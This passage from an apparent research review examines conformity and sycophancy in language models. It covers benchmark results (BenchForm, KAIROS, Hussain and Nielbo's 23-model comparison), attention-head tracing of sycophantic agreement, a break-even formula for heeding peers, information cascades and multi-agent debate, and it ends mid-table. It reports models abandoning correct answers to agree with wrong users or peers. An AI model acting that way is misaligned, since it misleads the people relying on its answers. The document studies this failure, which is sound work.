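A few researchers have looked inside models for what produces agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines how a wrong opinion in the prompt affects attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. A small group of early heads carried the stated opinion, and other heads retrieved the answer. The retrieval heads strongly encoded the right answer without the opinion, but strongly encoded the wrong one when the prompt included it. Intervening on the early heads substantially reduced agreement.

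This suggests that the opinion affects how the model arrives at its answer. It fits less well with the idea that the model first settles on the right answer and then hides it to be polite. But it does not distinguish copying from weighing evidence, because a model would have to carry the opinion forward to do either. The opinion also came from a user, so the results may not apply to a group of peers.

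Bito and colleagues compared the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B under different versions of the vote. To get a direction for normative influence, they subtracted the state under the secret ballot from the state under the public one. For informational influence, they used the difference between the states when the other participants had inspected the room and when they had not. The two directions had a negative cosine similarity up to about the 25th layer and became much more alike only in the last five layers.

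Bito and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the two kinds of influence differently, and describe the analysis as unfinished. A sentence about secret ballots and a sentence about wall colours would probably produce different internal states regardless of their effect on conformity. Comparing two differently worded prompts about the same kind of influence would be a useful control. If their directions were much more alike than the directions for the two kinds of influence, that would be better evidence that the model represents normative influence distinctly.

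### Does confidence matter?

All three explanations predict that a confident model should yield less, as long as the group's pull is roughly constant. Zhu and colleagues' results on text questions fit this prediction. In their picture experiments, however, Bellina and colleagues found no significant effect of confidence after accounting for difficulty.

One reason for the difference may be that Zhu and colleagues included answers that the models had barely preferred, while Bellina and colleagues kept only answers given with certainty. Even when answers look equally certain, a model can give up some more readily than others. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the switch rate at zero entropy ranged from about 5 per cent to 49 per cent, depending on the model and the task.

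The studies also differ in how they treat difficulty. Zhu and colleagues did not compare questions of equal difficulty, so part of the effect they attribute to confidence may come from something else that makes a question hard, such as an especially tempting wrong answer. Bellina and colleagues took difficulty into account but had only a rough measure of confidence.

The most likely explanation is that confidence does matter, but a probability near 1 is a poor measure of how much contradiction an answer can withstand. A model may be certain about two pairs of colours but have much stronger visual evidence for one pair than for the other. The distance between the colours would then predict conformity better than the probability does. An experimenter could test this by including pictures on which the model is unsure and measuring confidence as the gap between the scores of the two letters.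 If the effect of colour distance then shrank towards zero, difficulty would matter mainly because it makes models less confident. If the effect stayed the same, something else about hard pictures would have to explain it, perhaps that the group's answer is closer to being right.

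## Do larger and newer models escape the effect?

If models yield mostly where their own evidence is weak, a better model should yield less on any given question, because it is more likely to know the answer. People often confuse two versions of this idea: that size itself protects a model, so a large model holds on to its answers better than a small one that knows just as much, and that accuracy protects a model whatever its size. A more pessimistic view accepts that accuracy protects a model but doubts that the protection lasts, because people give better models harder work, which keeps them near the limit of their competence, where a group can sway them.

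### Size and accuracy

Hussain and Nielbo's comparison of 23 models suggests that a model's accuracy matters more than its size. More accurate models conformed less, with correlations of −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA, so accuracy accounts for about 41 and 24 per cent of the variation in conformity between models. Lucky guesses explain little of this on MMLU, where the correlation was still −0.62 after they dropped the answers that a single wrong peer could overturn. On GPQA it weakened to −0.40, just short of the usual threshold for significance with 23 models.

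Model size, however, barely predicted conformity. Hussain and Nielbo measured size by active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, which are all of them in a dense model but only a fraction in a mixture-of-experts model. Active parameters ranged from 2.4 to 70 billion, and their correlation with conformity was 0.01 on MMLU, 0.10 on GPQA and 0.18 on SimpleQA. Conformity also varied widely among three dense models of almost the same size. When four peers answered wrongly, Yi-1.5 34B abandoned 1.8 per cent of its correct MMLU answers, Command R 35B abandoned 56.9 per cent and Seed-OSS 36B abandoned 58.5 per cent.

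Hussain and Nielbo conclude that there is no relation with size, which is a little stronger than their data allow. With 23 models, a correlation of 0.01 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.4. The eight models with fewer than 5 billion active parameters also differ from the rest in other ways. All eight are mixture-of-experts models, and all but one date from 2025 or later. If newer training makes models more resistant, it could hide a disadvantage of being small. The comparison also doesn't test very small models, since every model in it has at least 14 billion parameters in total.

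Soffer and colleagues tested twelve models, some of them small. Larger models tended to conform less, but the rank correlation between size and conformity was −0.47, which is not significant. Averaged over eight tasks, conformity was 27.8 per cent for the two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, 10.4 per cent for the six with 7 to 14 billion and 7.1 per cent for the four with 27 billion or more. Much of the first drop comes from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which conformed on 40.8 per cent of all trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent.

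When the models reasoned before answering, the correlation between size and conformity strengthened to −0.78 and became significant. The four largest models then conformed on 2.6 per cent of trials, against 14.3 per cent for the two smallest. This is some evidence that larger models conform less than smaller ones when they can reason first.

Soffer and colleagues argue that larger models conform less because they can solve more of the tasks. This is plausible, but they did not test the effect of accuracy separately from that of size. The two had a rank correlation of 0.95 across their twelve models, so the results can't show which one matters. Comparing models of different sizes but equal accuracy would be more informative, and an earlier benchmark contains one such pair.

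### Checking BenchForm

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark that other researchers cite as evidence that larger models are less susceptible to social influence. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Weng and colleagues deliberately chose hard tasks, citing Baron and colleagues for the idea that people conform more when a task is difficult. Some of the tasks, such as working out the order of five objects, can be solved by logic, while others, such as recommending a film or spotting sarcasm, depend partly on judgment.

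Each model answered under five protocols, with six scripted peers in all but the first.

- **Raw:** the model answers alone.
- **Correct Guidance:** the peers give the right answer before the model responds.
- **Wrong Guidance:** the peers give the same wrong answer before the model responds.
- **Trust:** the prompt contains five earlier discussions in which the peers were right, and they are wrong on the current question.
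- **Doubt:** the peers were wrong in the earlier discussions, and they are right on the current question.

The claim about scale is based on the independence rate, which is the share of questions a model gets right alone that it also gets right under both Trust and Doubt. This is an odd measure of resistance, because the peers in Doubt are right, and a model that fails there has rejected its own correct answer, apparently out of distrust of the group. Wrong Guidance is much closer to the other experiments with wrong peers. Weng and colleagues call the Wrong Guidance result a conformity rate, but they count any change from right to wrong, so it is a harmful revision rate.

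The table gives results for the four families whose sizes are public. Arrows run from the smallest model to the largest, and all rates are percentages.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Solo accuracy | Independence rate | Harmful revision under Wrong Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 7 → 72 | 52.9 → 69.1 | 20.3 → 57.6 | 95.1 → 28.9 |
| Llama 3 | 8 → 70 | 55.4 → 65.6 | 21.1 → 28.6 | 61.1 → 14.7 |
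| Llama 3.1 | 8 → 70 → 405 | 53.0 → 64.1 → 74.1 | 7.8 → 26.4 → 56.1 | 35.3 → 9.2 → 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 → 27 | 62.4 → 62.4 | 29.9 → 28.0 | 60.9 → 39.7 |

In BenchForm, independence rose with size in three model families and fell slightly in Gemma 2. Harmful revision under Wrong Guidance, the more relevant measure, was lower in the largest model than in the smallest in every family. This result supports the claim about scale better than the figure people usually quote. But accuracy also rose with size in three of the four families, which could explain most of the apparent benefit of size.

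Gemma 2 is the exception. Its two models were equally accurate alone, but the larger one gave up a smaller share of its correct answers, by 21 percentage points. This is the best evidence in BenchForm that size itself matters, but it comes from only one pair of models, and models with equal average accuracy can still differ on individual tasks.

The results for Llama 3.1 are more misleading. The 70-billion-parameter model was more accurate with wrong peers (73.7 per cent) than alone (64.1), and much less accurate with correct peers (45.4). On a task with two possible answers, which asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, it scored 57.7 per cent alone, 96.7 per cent with wrong peers and 8.3 per cent with correct peers. It mostly picked the answer its peers had not given. Its low rate of harmful revision therefore comes partly from contradicting the group, which is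 not evidence of better judgment.

Large models also resisted less when their peers had a good record. Llama 3 70B gave up 14.7 per cent of its correct answers under Wrong Guidance but 44.4 per cent under Trust, where the peers had first been right five times in a row. GPT-4o's rate rose from 24.4 to 37.9 per cent. It is reasonable to give such peers more weight, but this means that a model that rarely gives in to unfamiliar peers may do so more often with colleagues who are usually competent.

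### Newer open-weight models

Newer models, like larger ones, do not reliably conform less. The models Hussain and Nielbo tested include two pairs of similar total size from successive generations of the same family. The table shows how much each of these models conformed to four wrong peers.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B (2026) | 3.4% | 23.9% | 43.8% |
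| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 8.7% | 42.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 9.2% | 38.9% | 68.3% |

The newer Qwen model conformed far less on all three tests, although it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. The newer Gemma model did about as well as its predecessor on two tests and worse on the third. Yi-1.5 34B, the most resistant model on the two multiple-choice tests, dates from 2024.

Capability is also a poor guide to conformity when the pressure concerns opinions. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed in 79 per cent of the cases where it privately disagreed, and Llama 3.3 70B in 92 per cent. GPT-4o mini, the weakest model in the set, conformed least, at 64 per cent. The paper attributes the differences to how companies train their models, but it did not vary the training, so this is a guess. The scenarios also have no correct answers for a capable model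 to know.

### Six frontier models and ten sentences

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models well behind the best current systems. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They chose a task that should be easy for a language model, filling in the blank in each of ten sentences like those on an old American college entrance exam. One was "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ______."

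A word counted as a model's own if the model used it in at least five of its 100 attempts to fill a blank. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied words the tested model had never used. Some were near synonyms of the tested model's favourite word, some shared part of its meaning and some meant something very different. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou paired the favourite with each of the other words and added two filler words with distant meanings to make four options. The group always named the word in the pair that the model chose less often when it answered alone.

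Even ten participants could not move the models towards an implausible answer. They shifted the models by an average of 49 percentage points towards another of the models' own words and 30 towards a near synonym, but not at all towards a distant word.

On some questions, the group changed a model's answer almost completely. For a sentence about the view from a summit, GPT-6 Sol chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" in all 100 solo trials. After two participants had said "spectacular", it chose that word 99 times. Ten participants who said "impressive" shifted its choice by one percentage point. In rare cases, models moved away from the group's answer. One model chose "deserted" over "empty" 43 per cent of the time alone, but 2 per cent of the time after ten participants had chosen "deserted".

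All six models were open to influence, but the results are a poor basis for ranking them. With ten participants, the shift towards a model's own words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. These averages rest on few questions, only two for Gemini 4 Argon, and each model had its own set of words. The order also depends on the kind of word. In averages calculated from the published results for single questions, GPT-6 Sol shifted more than GPT-6 Luna towards its own words (68 points against 36) but less towards near synonyms (27 against 35).

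The experiment suggests that current models move among answers they already treat as plausible. When a question is well within a model's competence, there is usually one plausible answer and the alternatives are clearly wrong, much as "disgusting" is a poor choice for the soup. Near the limit of its competence, a wrong answer can seem almost as good as the right one. If models treat hard questions as they treated these sentences, a group should be able to move even the newest models towards a plausible wrong answer, but not towards an absurd one.

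But the sentences are easy, and replacing "dread" with "anxiety" is not a mistake, so a model has little reason to resist the change. When the group's answer is wrong, the same model may keep its own answer much longer, especially if it can check it. The distant words, which come closest to errors, had no effect. That is good evidence that these models resist a group on easy questions, but it doesn't show what they do on hard ones.

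Rajasekaran and Vasileiou speculate that a few agents could lead a model to a distant answer in small steps by suggesting each plausible change. They did not test this. The model might accept every step, or it might return to its preferred word as soon as that word was an option again.

Two other studies make it unlikely that frontier models are immune to social influence when there is a right answer. Jawaid and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that unanimous scripted peers overturned correct answers about images. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 sometimes switched to a user's wrong suggestion even on questions where it had shown no doubt. Neither study tested whether a model yields more to peers as questions get harder for it.

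### A limit that moves

The moving-limit argument has two premises. The first is that a model's resistance to social influence depends on how hard a question is *for that model*, rather than on how hard it is in general. The second is that people give better models harder questions. If both hold, resistance will improve with each generation on any fixed set of questions but may hardly change in actual use.

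Replacing Qwen3 32B with Qwen3.6 35B on questions like those in MMLU would cut conformity to four wrong peers from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent. If the new model were then given harder questions, like those in GPQA, its conformity would rise to 23.9 per cent, above the old model's rate on the MMLU questions. Part of that increase would come from the model giving up lucky guesses, so it would not necessarily give up more answers that it knew.

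BenchForm's single-task results give some support to the first premise. In one task, the model works out from a person's schedule when they could have done something. In another, it tracks three objects as people swap them. The table shows each model's accuracy when it answers alone and when six peers give wrong answers.

| Model | Schedules | Swapped objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 48.3% → 0.0% | 27.7% → 1.4% |
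| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% → 8.0% | 25.5% → 4.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0% → 96.0% | 31.8% → 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% → 99.0% | 34.6% → 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.7% → 99.3% | 35.5% → 23.2% |

On the schedules, wrong peers caused the small models to lose most of their correct answers but barely affected the large models, which had mastered the task. On the swapped objects, where no model did clearly better than chance, the large models lost accuracy too. The same model can therefore resist wrong peers almost completely on one task and still be easily swayed by them on another.

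The task with swapped objects is beyond these models' limit, though, so the correct answers they lost there may have been lucky guesses rather than answers they knew. Putting five objects in order is of intermediate difficulty and so more informative. GPT-4o was right 69.1 per cent of the time alone and 55.0 per cent with wrong peers. If it had guessed evenly among five options whenever it didn't know, guesses would account for only about 8 points of its solo accuracy. It lost 14 points, so it probably gave up some answers that it had worked out. Llama 3.1 405B lost about 2 points on the same task, from 76.8 to 74.6 per cent, so being near the limit evidently doesn't make every large model yield.

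Soffer and colleagues' largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, also fits the argument. It was one of the four models that gave up 32 to 40 per cent of their correct answers on MMLU-Pro. But among models with at least 27 billion parameters, conformity exceeded 20 per cent in only two of 36 task-model pairs. The study offers limited support, because average accuracy did not significantly predict average conformity across the twelve models when they answered immediately. Bellina and colleagues assert that large models remain vulnerable at the limit of their competence, but they did not compare models at that limit.

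Some models are also much more resistant to social influence than others at any level of difficulty. Yi-1.5 34B changed 10.1 per cent of its correct answers on GPQA, a smaller share than many models changed on the easier MMLU. Training can apparently affect a model's resistance as well as its knowledge, so a later generation might be more or less resistant even at the limit of its competence.

None of these experiments tests the second premise, which is about how people use models. It is plausible because an agent that can handle longer or more difficult assignments will tend to get them. But a hard assignment contains many easy steps, and an agent could be near its limit in only a few of them. Much also depends on whether the agent can check the harder work. A better model that can run its code or redo a calculation has grounds for rejecting a wrong consensus that it wouldn't have from memory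 alone.

The moving-limit argument seems to me the most reasonable reading of the results, but it is an inference from older and mostly smaller models.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would ask frontier models each question many times without peers, then group the questions by each model's own success rate, for example 95 to 100 per cent, 80 to 95 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent. Separate trials would then measure how often the model gives up a correct answer. If the same trials were used for both, questions on which the model did well by chance would look easier than they are.

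As in any comparison of easy and hard questions, the wrong answers would have to be equally plausible at every level of difficulty, and the experimenter would have to subtract the answer changes that happen without peers. Each model should be tested both with and without reasoning before it answers.

The most useful test compares a weaker and a stronger model at the same solo success rate. If the stronger model conforms less often on questions that both get right 80 per cent of the time alone, progress brings some protection beyond accuracy. If both conform equally often, the stronger model is protected only by its higher accuracy and will lose that advantage on harder work. Telling a conformity rate of 20 per cent from one of 30 per cent takes about 290 questions per group, assuming one trial per question and the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

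No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. Soffer and colleagues come closest, since they used peers that gave wrong answers and ranked the tasks separately for each model. But they based each model's ranking on the accuracy of the other eleven models, compared whole tasks rather than individual questions, and tested no model with more than 72 billion parameters.

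## Do peers correct an agent as often as they mislead it?

Most conformity experiments use peers that are always wrong, so listening to them can only do harm. When agents work together, their peers are sometimes right, and an agent that never changed its answer would keep all its own mistakes. To measure whether an agent benefits from its peers, experimenters must count both the wrong answers the peers correct and the right answers they overturn.

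### Unanimous peers, right and wrong

Qu and colleagues measured how often peers corrected a model and how often they misled it in the same experiment. Four small models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, including logic puzzles, school science and common misconceptions. The models then saw short answers from six scripted peers and answered again, with their first answer still in the conversation. In one condition all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and in another they all gave the right one. The comparison condition was a split group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

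Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. When peers were unanimously wrong rather than split, the rate of harmful revision rose from 15.6 to 62.9 per cent. When peers were unanimously correct rather than split, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent. Wrong peers caused the larger increase in all seven datasets, but not in every one of the four models.

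| Model | Right answers lost (split → all wrong) | Wrong answers corrected (split → all correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

Qwen followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma seldom followed in either case. In Mistral, correct peers caused the larger increase. Because the models differ so much, their average is a poor predictor of how a fifth model would behave.

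Using the split group as the baseline also exaggerates the difference. The right answer already leads there by three votes to one, so a unanimously correct group only extends the lead, while a unanimously wrong group reverses it. Qu and colleagues' control with six unsure peers would be a more neutral baseline, but they report only how often answers changed in it, not in which direction. The final rates, 62.9 and 51.5 per cent, differ by about 11 points, whereas the increases over the split group differ by about 28.

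In the 23 larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested, by contrast, correct peers succeeded more often than wrong peers on all three tests. On MMLU, four unanimous correct peers repaired 59.6 per cent of wrong answers, while four unanimous wrong peers overturned 25.1 per cent of correct ones. The gap was smaller on GPQA (70.0 against 58.9 per cent) and SimpleQA (94.3 against 82.2). Language models are evidently not always easier to mislead than to correct, but it is unclear why the two studies disagree, because they differ in their models, in the number of peers and in whether the model sees its first answer again.

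Qu and colleagues caution that the questions a model got wrong are probably harder than those it got right, which may limit how much correct peers can help. Difficulty could also make correction easier, since models tend to yield more on harder questions and can copy a peer's multiple-choice answer without solving the question. But some wrong answers come from firm misconceptions, which a model may defend as strongly as a right answer.

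A follow-up analysis in the same paper largely avoids this problem because it covers only questions the models first got wrong. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it 56.8 per cent of the time. When all six gave the right answer, the models switched to it 52.7 per cent of the time (slightly different from the 51.5 above because it includes trials with authority labels). Models that were already wrong therefore followed the group about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With correct peers, the models switched to a different wrong answer that no peer had given another 19.9 per cent of the time, so some of the failure to accept a correction is instability.

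Giving one of the six peers a label such as team leader or research director had a smaller effect than unanimity. In the split group, the label raised harmful revision from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent and lowered correction from 32.7 to 30.4 per cent. In the unanimous groups, it raised both rates by 2 to 3 percentage points.

In a second experiment, one to five labelled peers gave one answer and the remaining peers gave another. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to their answer rose by about 30 points when it was right and 28 points when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to authority, but each added label also moved one more peer to that side, which grew from a minority of one to a majority of five. To isolate the effect of the labels, an experimenter would have to keep the votes fixed and change only which peers are labelled.

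### Peers with a history

Agents that work together repeatedly can learn how far to trust one another. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz with three to six other players. The model first sees four earlier rounds, including its own and its peers' answers, then a new question the peers have already answered.

Song and colleagues vary the share of earlier rounds in which the peers agreed with the model, from none to all, and call this share trust. It measures agreement, not accuracy, so a peer that shared all the model's mistakes would count as fully trusted. The later published version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, uses the more accurate word "rapport".

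On the new question, each peer is equally likely to repeat the model's solo answer, give a tempting wrong answer that differs from the model's, or give a third answer. The third answer is the least plausible wrong option if the model's solo answer was right, and the correct answer if it was wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the five models, before any extra training.

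| Earlier rounds in which peers agreed | Right answers kept against a tempting wrong answer | Right answers kept against an implausible one | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 73.6% | 67.1% |
| All | 54.0% | 51.2% | 72.5% |

Past agreement made the peers more influential whether they were right or wrong, but it did more harm than good. Resistance to tempting wrong answers fell by 13.5 points and resistance to implausible ones by 22.4 points, while correction rose by only 5.4 points. Still, as in Hussain and Nielbo's study, correct peers corrected wrong answers more often than wrong peers overturned right ones.

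A record of which peers had been right could help an agent choose whom to listen to, but there is little sign so far that agents manage this. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), a memory of earlier exchanges changed which peers agents consulted but did not detectably improve their answers. Reading a peer's answer led one agent to replace "North Sea" with the correct "Yellowcraig", and another to replace a correct "yes" with "insufficient information".

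Song and colleagues also calculate whether the quiz leaves a model more or less accurate overall. If p is its solo accuracy, R the share of right answers it keeps and U the share of wrong answers it corrects, its accuracy afterwards is

A′ = pR + (1 − p)U

Accuracy falls when the right answers lost, p(1 − R), outnumber the wrong answers repaired, (1 − p)U. Song and colleagues argue that this happens in every model because models lose right answers at a higher rate than they repair wrong ones, and they usually start with more right answers than wrong ones.

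Their own tables include exceptions. On hard mathematics problems, where the five original models alone answered only 23 to 40 per cent correctly, four of the five became more accurate with peers. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, rose from 40.2 to 43.8 per cent. On knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 3B rose from 56.0 to 57.2 per cent. A model that starts above 50 per cent can improve only if it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than it loses of its right ones. This result therefore contradicts the first reason too, although such a small change could be due to chance.

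The design of KAIROS also makes a loss of accuracy likely. Each peer has only a one in three chance of giving the correct answer, whether or not the model is right. Most of these models would do better to ignore such peers on most subjects, so the benchmark can't show whether more accurate peers would help them.

### When does listening pay?

The gains in mathematics are easier to understand in light of how many answers a model had right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found the same effect without peers by asking 29 open-weight models to revise their own answers. On yes-or-no questions about a text, Llama 3.1 70B repaired 35.0 per cent of its wrong answers and lost only 5.4 per cent of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had been right 89 per cent of the time. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B repaired the same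 share of its wrong answers and lost 19.1 per cent of its right ones, yet its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started with only 17 per cent right.

The same accounting gives a rule for when an agent should listen to a unanimous group. Let p be the agent's solo accuracy, h its harmful revision rate against wrong peers, b its receptivity to correct peers, and q the probability that the group is right. Assume for now that q is the same whether or not the agent is right, and that a correct group never makes a correct agent change its answer.

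The agent is wrong and the group right on a share (1 − p)q of questions, and the agent then switches to the right answer at rate b. The agent is right and the group wrong on a share p(1 − q), and the agent then loses its answer at rate h. The net change in accuracy is

Δ = q(1 − p)b − (1 − q)ph

Setting this to zero gives the break-even value of q:

q* = ph / (ph + (1 − p)b)

The rule is easier to interpret as odds:

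q* / (1 − q*) = [p / (1 − p)] × (h / b)

If an agent yields equally often to right and wrong groups, h equals b and q* equals p, so it gains only from a group more accurate than itself. If it yields more often to right groups, it can gain even from a group somewhat less accurate than itself.

The table applies this to Hussain and Nielbo's averages. MMLU accuracy is averaged over the 57 subjects. The middle columns show how many answers per 100 questions the agent would change from right to wrong if the group were always wrong, and from wrong to right if the group were always right.

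| Test | Solo accuracy | Lost to an always-wrong group | Repaired by an always-right group | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.6% | 18.7 | 15.1 | 0.55 |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 21.7 | 44.2 | 0.33 |
| SimpleQA | 9.4% | 7.7 | 85.4 | 0.08 |

A wrong group overturned more than twice the share of correct answers on GPQA as on MMLU, but the models lost only slightly more answers per 100 questions because they had half as many correct answers to lose. They also had far more mistakes on GPQA for a correct group to fix. If the group were right half the time, listening to it would lower the average model's score by about 2 points on MMLU but raise it by about 11 on GPQA and 39 on SimpleQA. An agent near or beyond the limit of its competence loses its correct answers more easily, but listening can still improve its results. This calculation holds even if some of the correct answers were lucky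 guesses, because losing a correct guess lowers accuracy as much as losing an answer the agent knew.

The break-even point varies widely between models, which an average doesn't show. If each of the four models that Qu and colleagues tested were right on half the questions alone, the break-even q would be 0.49 for Qwen, 0.57 for Llama, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.79 for Gemma. With a group that was right 70 per cent of the time, Qwen would gain about 20 percentage points and Gemma would lose one. With a group that was right 40 per cent of the time, Qwen would lose 9 points and Gemma 4.5. Gemma loses less with a bad group because it resists influence, but for the same reason it gains little from a good one.

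The rule also roughly accounts for the KAIROS results. Qwen2.5 14B alone answered about 64 per cent of all the questions correctly. Using the rates in the earlier table, its break-even q is between 0.44 and 0.54, depending on the peers' history. On the mathematics problems its accuracy was 40.2 per cent, and the break-even q is between 0.23 and 0.31. The peers were right a third of the time, so the rule predicts that accuracy would fall overall but rise in mathematics. Overall accuracy did fall, to about 58 per cent, and accuracy in mathematics rose.

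This is only a rough check, because many KAIROS groups were divided and the rates are averages over all subjects. Low accuracy also doesn't guarantee a gain from peers. Llama 3.2 3B answered 30.0 per cent of programming questions correctly when alone and 24.0 per cent with peers.

The assumption that an agent never drops a right answer when its peers agree with it is nearly true for Qwen2.5 14B, which kept 95 to 99 per cent of such answers. It is badly wrong for some models, such as the version of Llama 3.1 70B that scored far lower in BenchForm with correct peers than alone. Such losses matter most when the agent is usually right. If an agent lost 5 per cent of its right answers when the group was correct, the break-even q would rise from 0.55 to 0.62 on MMLU, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 on GPQA.

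The rule compares listening to peers with keeping the first answer. Zhang's results suggest that the agent would make some of the same corrections if it answered again without peers, so not all of the gain should be credited to the group.

### When peers make the same mistakes

The other assumption is that the group is equally likely to be right whether the agent is right or wrong. This is more doubtful because it requires the group's mistakes to be unrelated to the agent's, and the same questions are often hard for different models.

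Shared mistakes make the peers' agreement less informative. Suppose four independent peers each answer 36.9 per cent of GPQA questions correctly and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options. They would all agree on only about 2 per cent of questions, but when they did, they would be right 76 per cent of the time, far above the break-even 33 per cent. If the four always gave the same answer, they would be unanimous on every question but right only 36.9 per cent of the time. Listening to them would then gain the agent less than 3 points, compared with about 28 on the few questions where independent peers agree.

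Mistakes that the peers share with the agent itself cause a different problem. Let q_R be the probability that the group is right when the agent is right, and q_W the probability that it is right when the agent is wrong. The net change becomes

Δ = (1 − p)q_W b − p(1 − q_R)h

Suppose a group is right on 85 per cent of the GPQA questions that the agent gets right, but on only 5 per cent of those it gets wrong. The group is right on 34.5 per cent of all questions, just above the break-even value, so the simpler formula predicts a gain of about one point. But the group is usually right only on questions the agent already gets right. The agent therefore fixes 2.2 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses 3.3 right ones, and its accuracy falls by about one point.

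The break-even value is low on hard tests because the agent makes many mistakes that a group could correct. If the group makes the same mistakes, most of that benefit disappears, but the harm also falls because the group is less often wrong when the agent is right. A group that always gave the agent's own answer would leave its accuracy unchanged. If a group is as accurate as the agent but makes some different mistakes, the number of questions that only the group gets right equals the number that only the agent gets right. The net change in accuracy is the share of questions in one of these sets multiplied by b − h. On GPQA, b − h is 0.11, so the gain would be about 2.6 points if the mistakes were independent, and would shrink towards zero as they overlapped more.

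Whether an agent should hear a group therefore depends less on the group's overall accuracy than on how often the group is right on questions the agent gets wrong. Even a low rate can be enough. If a group were right on half of the SimpleQA questions that the average model answers correctly, it would need to be right on only about 4.5 per cent of the others to break even.

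## What happens when the peers are live agents?

Unlike scripted peers, live agents make their own mistakes. They also influence the peers that influence them, which lets a single mistake spread.

### How one agent's error becomes the next agent's evidence

Suppose several agents take turns answering a question with two possible answers. Each agent first forms its own judgment, which is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It then reads the earlier answers, which come without reasons, and weighs them by Bayes' rule. If the evidence is balanced, it keeps its own judgment.

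1. The first agent misjudges the question and gives the wrong answer.
2. The second agent happens to make the same mistake and gives the same answer.
3. The third agent judges correctly, but sees two answers against its one judgment. Its odds of being right are 7/3 × (3/7)² = 3/7, or a probability of 30 per cent, so it gives the wrong answer too.
4. The fourth agent also judges correctly and sees three wrong answers. The third answer adds no information, because that agent would have given it whatever its own judgment was. Even an agent that realises this has only 30 per cent confidence in its own judgment. If it counts all three answers as independent, it has 16 per cent.
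5. The tenth agent sees nine matching answers that rest on just two judgments. If it counts all nine, it gives its own judgment about a 0.1 per cent chance of being right.

Economists call this an information cascade. It begins as soon as two successive judgments agree and nothing earlier outweighs them. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. When each judgment is right with probability q, a long chain settles on the wrong answer with probability

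(1 − q)² / [q² + (1 − q)²]

The table compares this with one agent alone and with a majority vote of nine agents who don't see one another's answers.

| Accuracy of each judgment | One agent is wrong | The chain settles on the wrong answer | The vote of nine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 30.8% | 26.7% |

The chain does better than a single agent at every level, so it makes sense for each agent to read the earlier answers. But the chain leaves most of the later agents' judgments unused, and it ends in error much more often on harder questions, even though these agents weigh the evidence correctly. Agents that make the same mistakes as each other would do worse than the table shows, both in a chain and in a vote.

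A cascade can also build from round to round in a debate. An answer that spreads in the second round looks better supported in the third. But agents in a debate usually give reasons too, which could stop a cascade if the agent with the right judgment explains it before giving it up.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

Groups of agents often answer less accurately after a debate than if they had just voted on their first answers. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents, built from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each agent gave an answer and its reasons, then read the other two responses and answered again, for two rounds of debate. The majority's final answer counted as the group's answer. Each result is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

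Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and seven did on MMLU. Six gained accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy for some of the groups, first from a vote on their initial answers and then after debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
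|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
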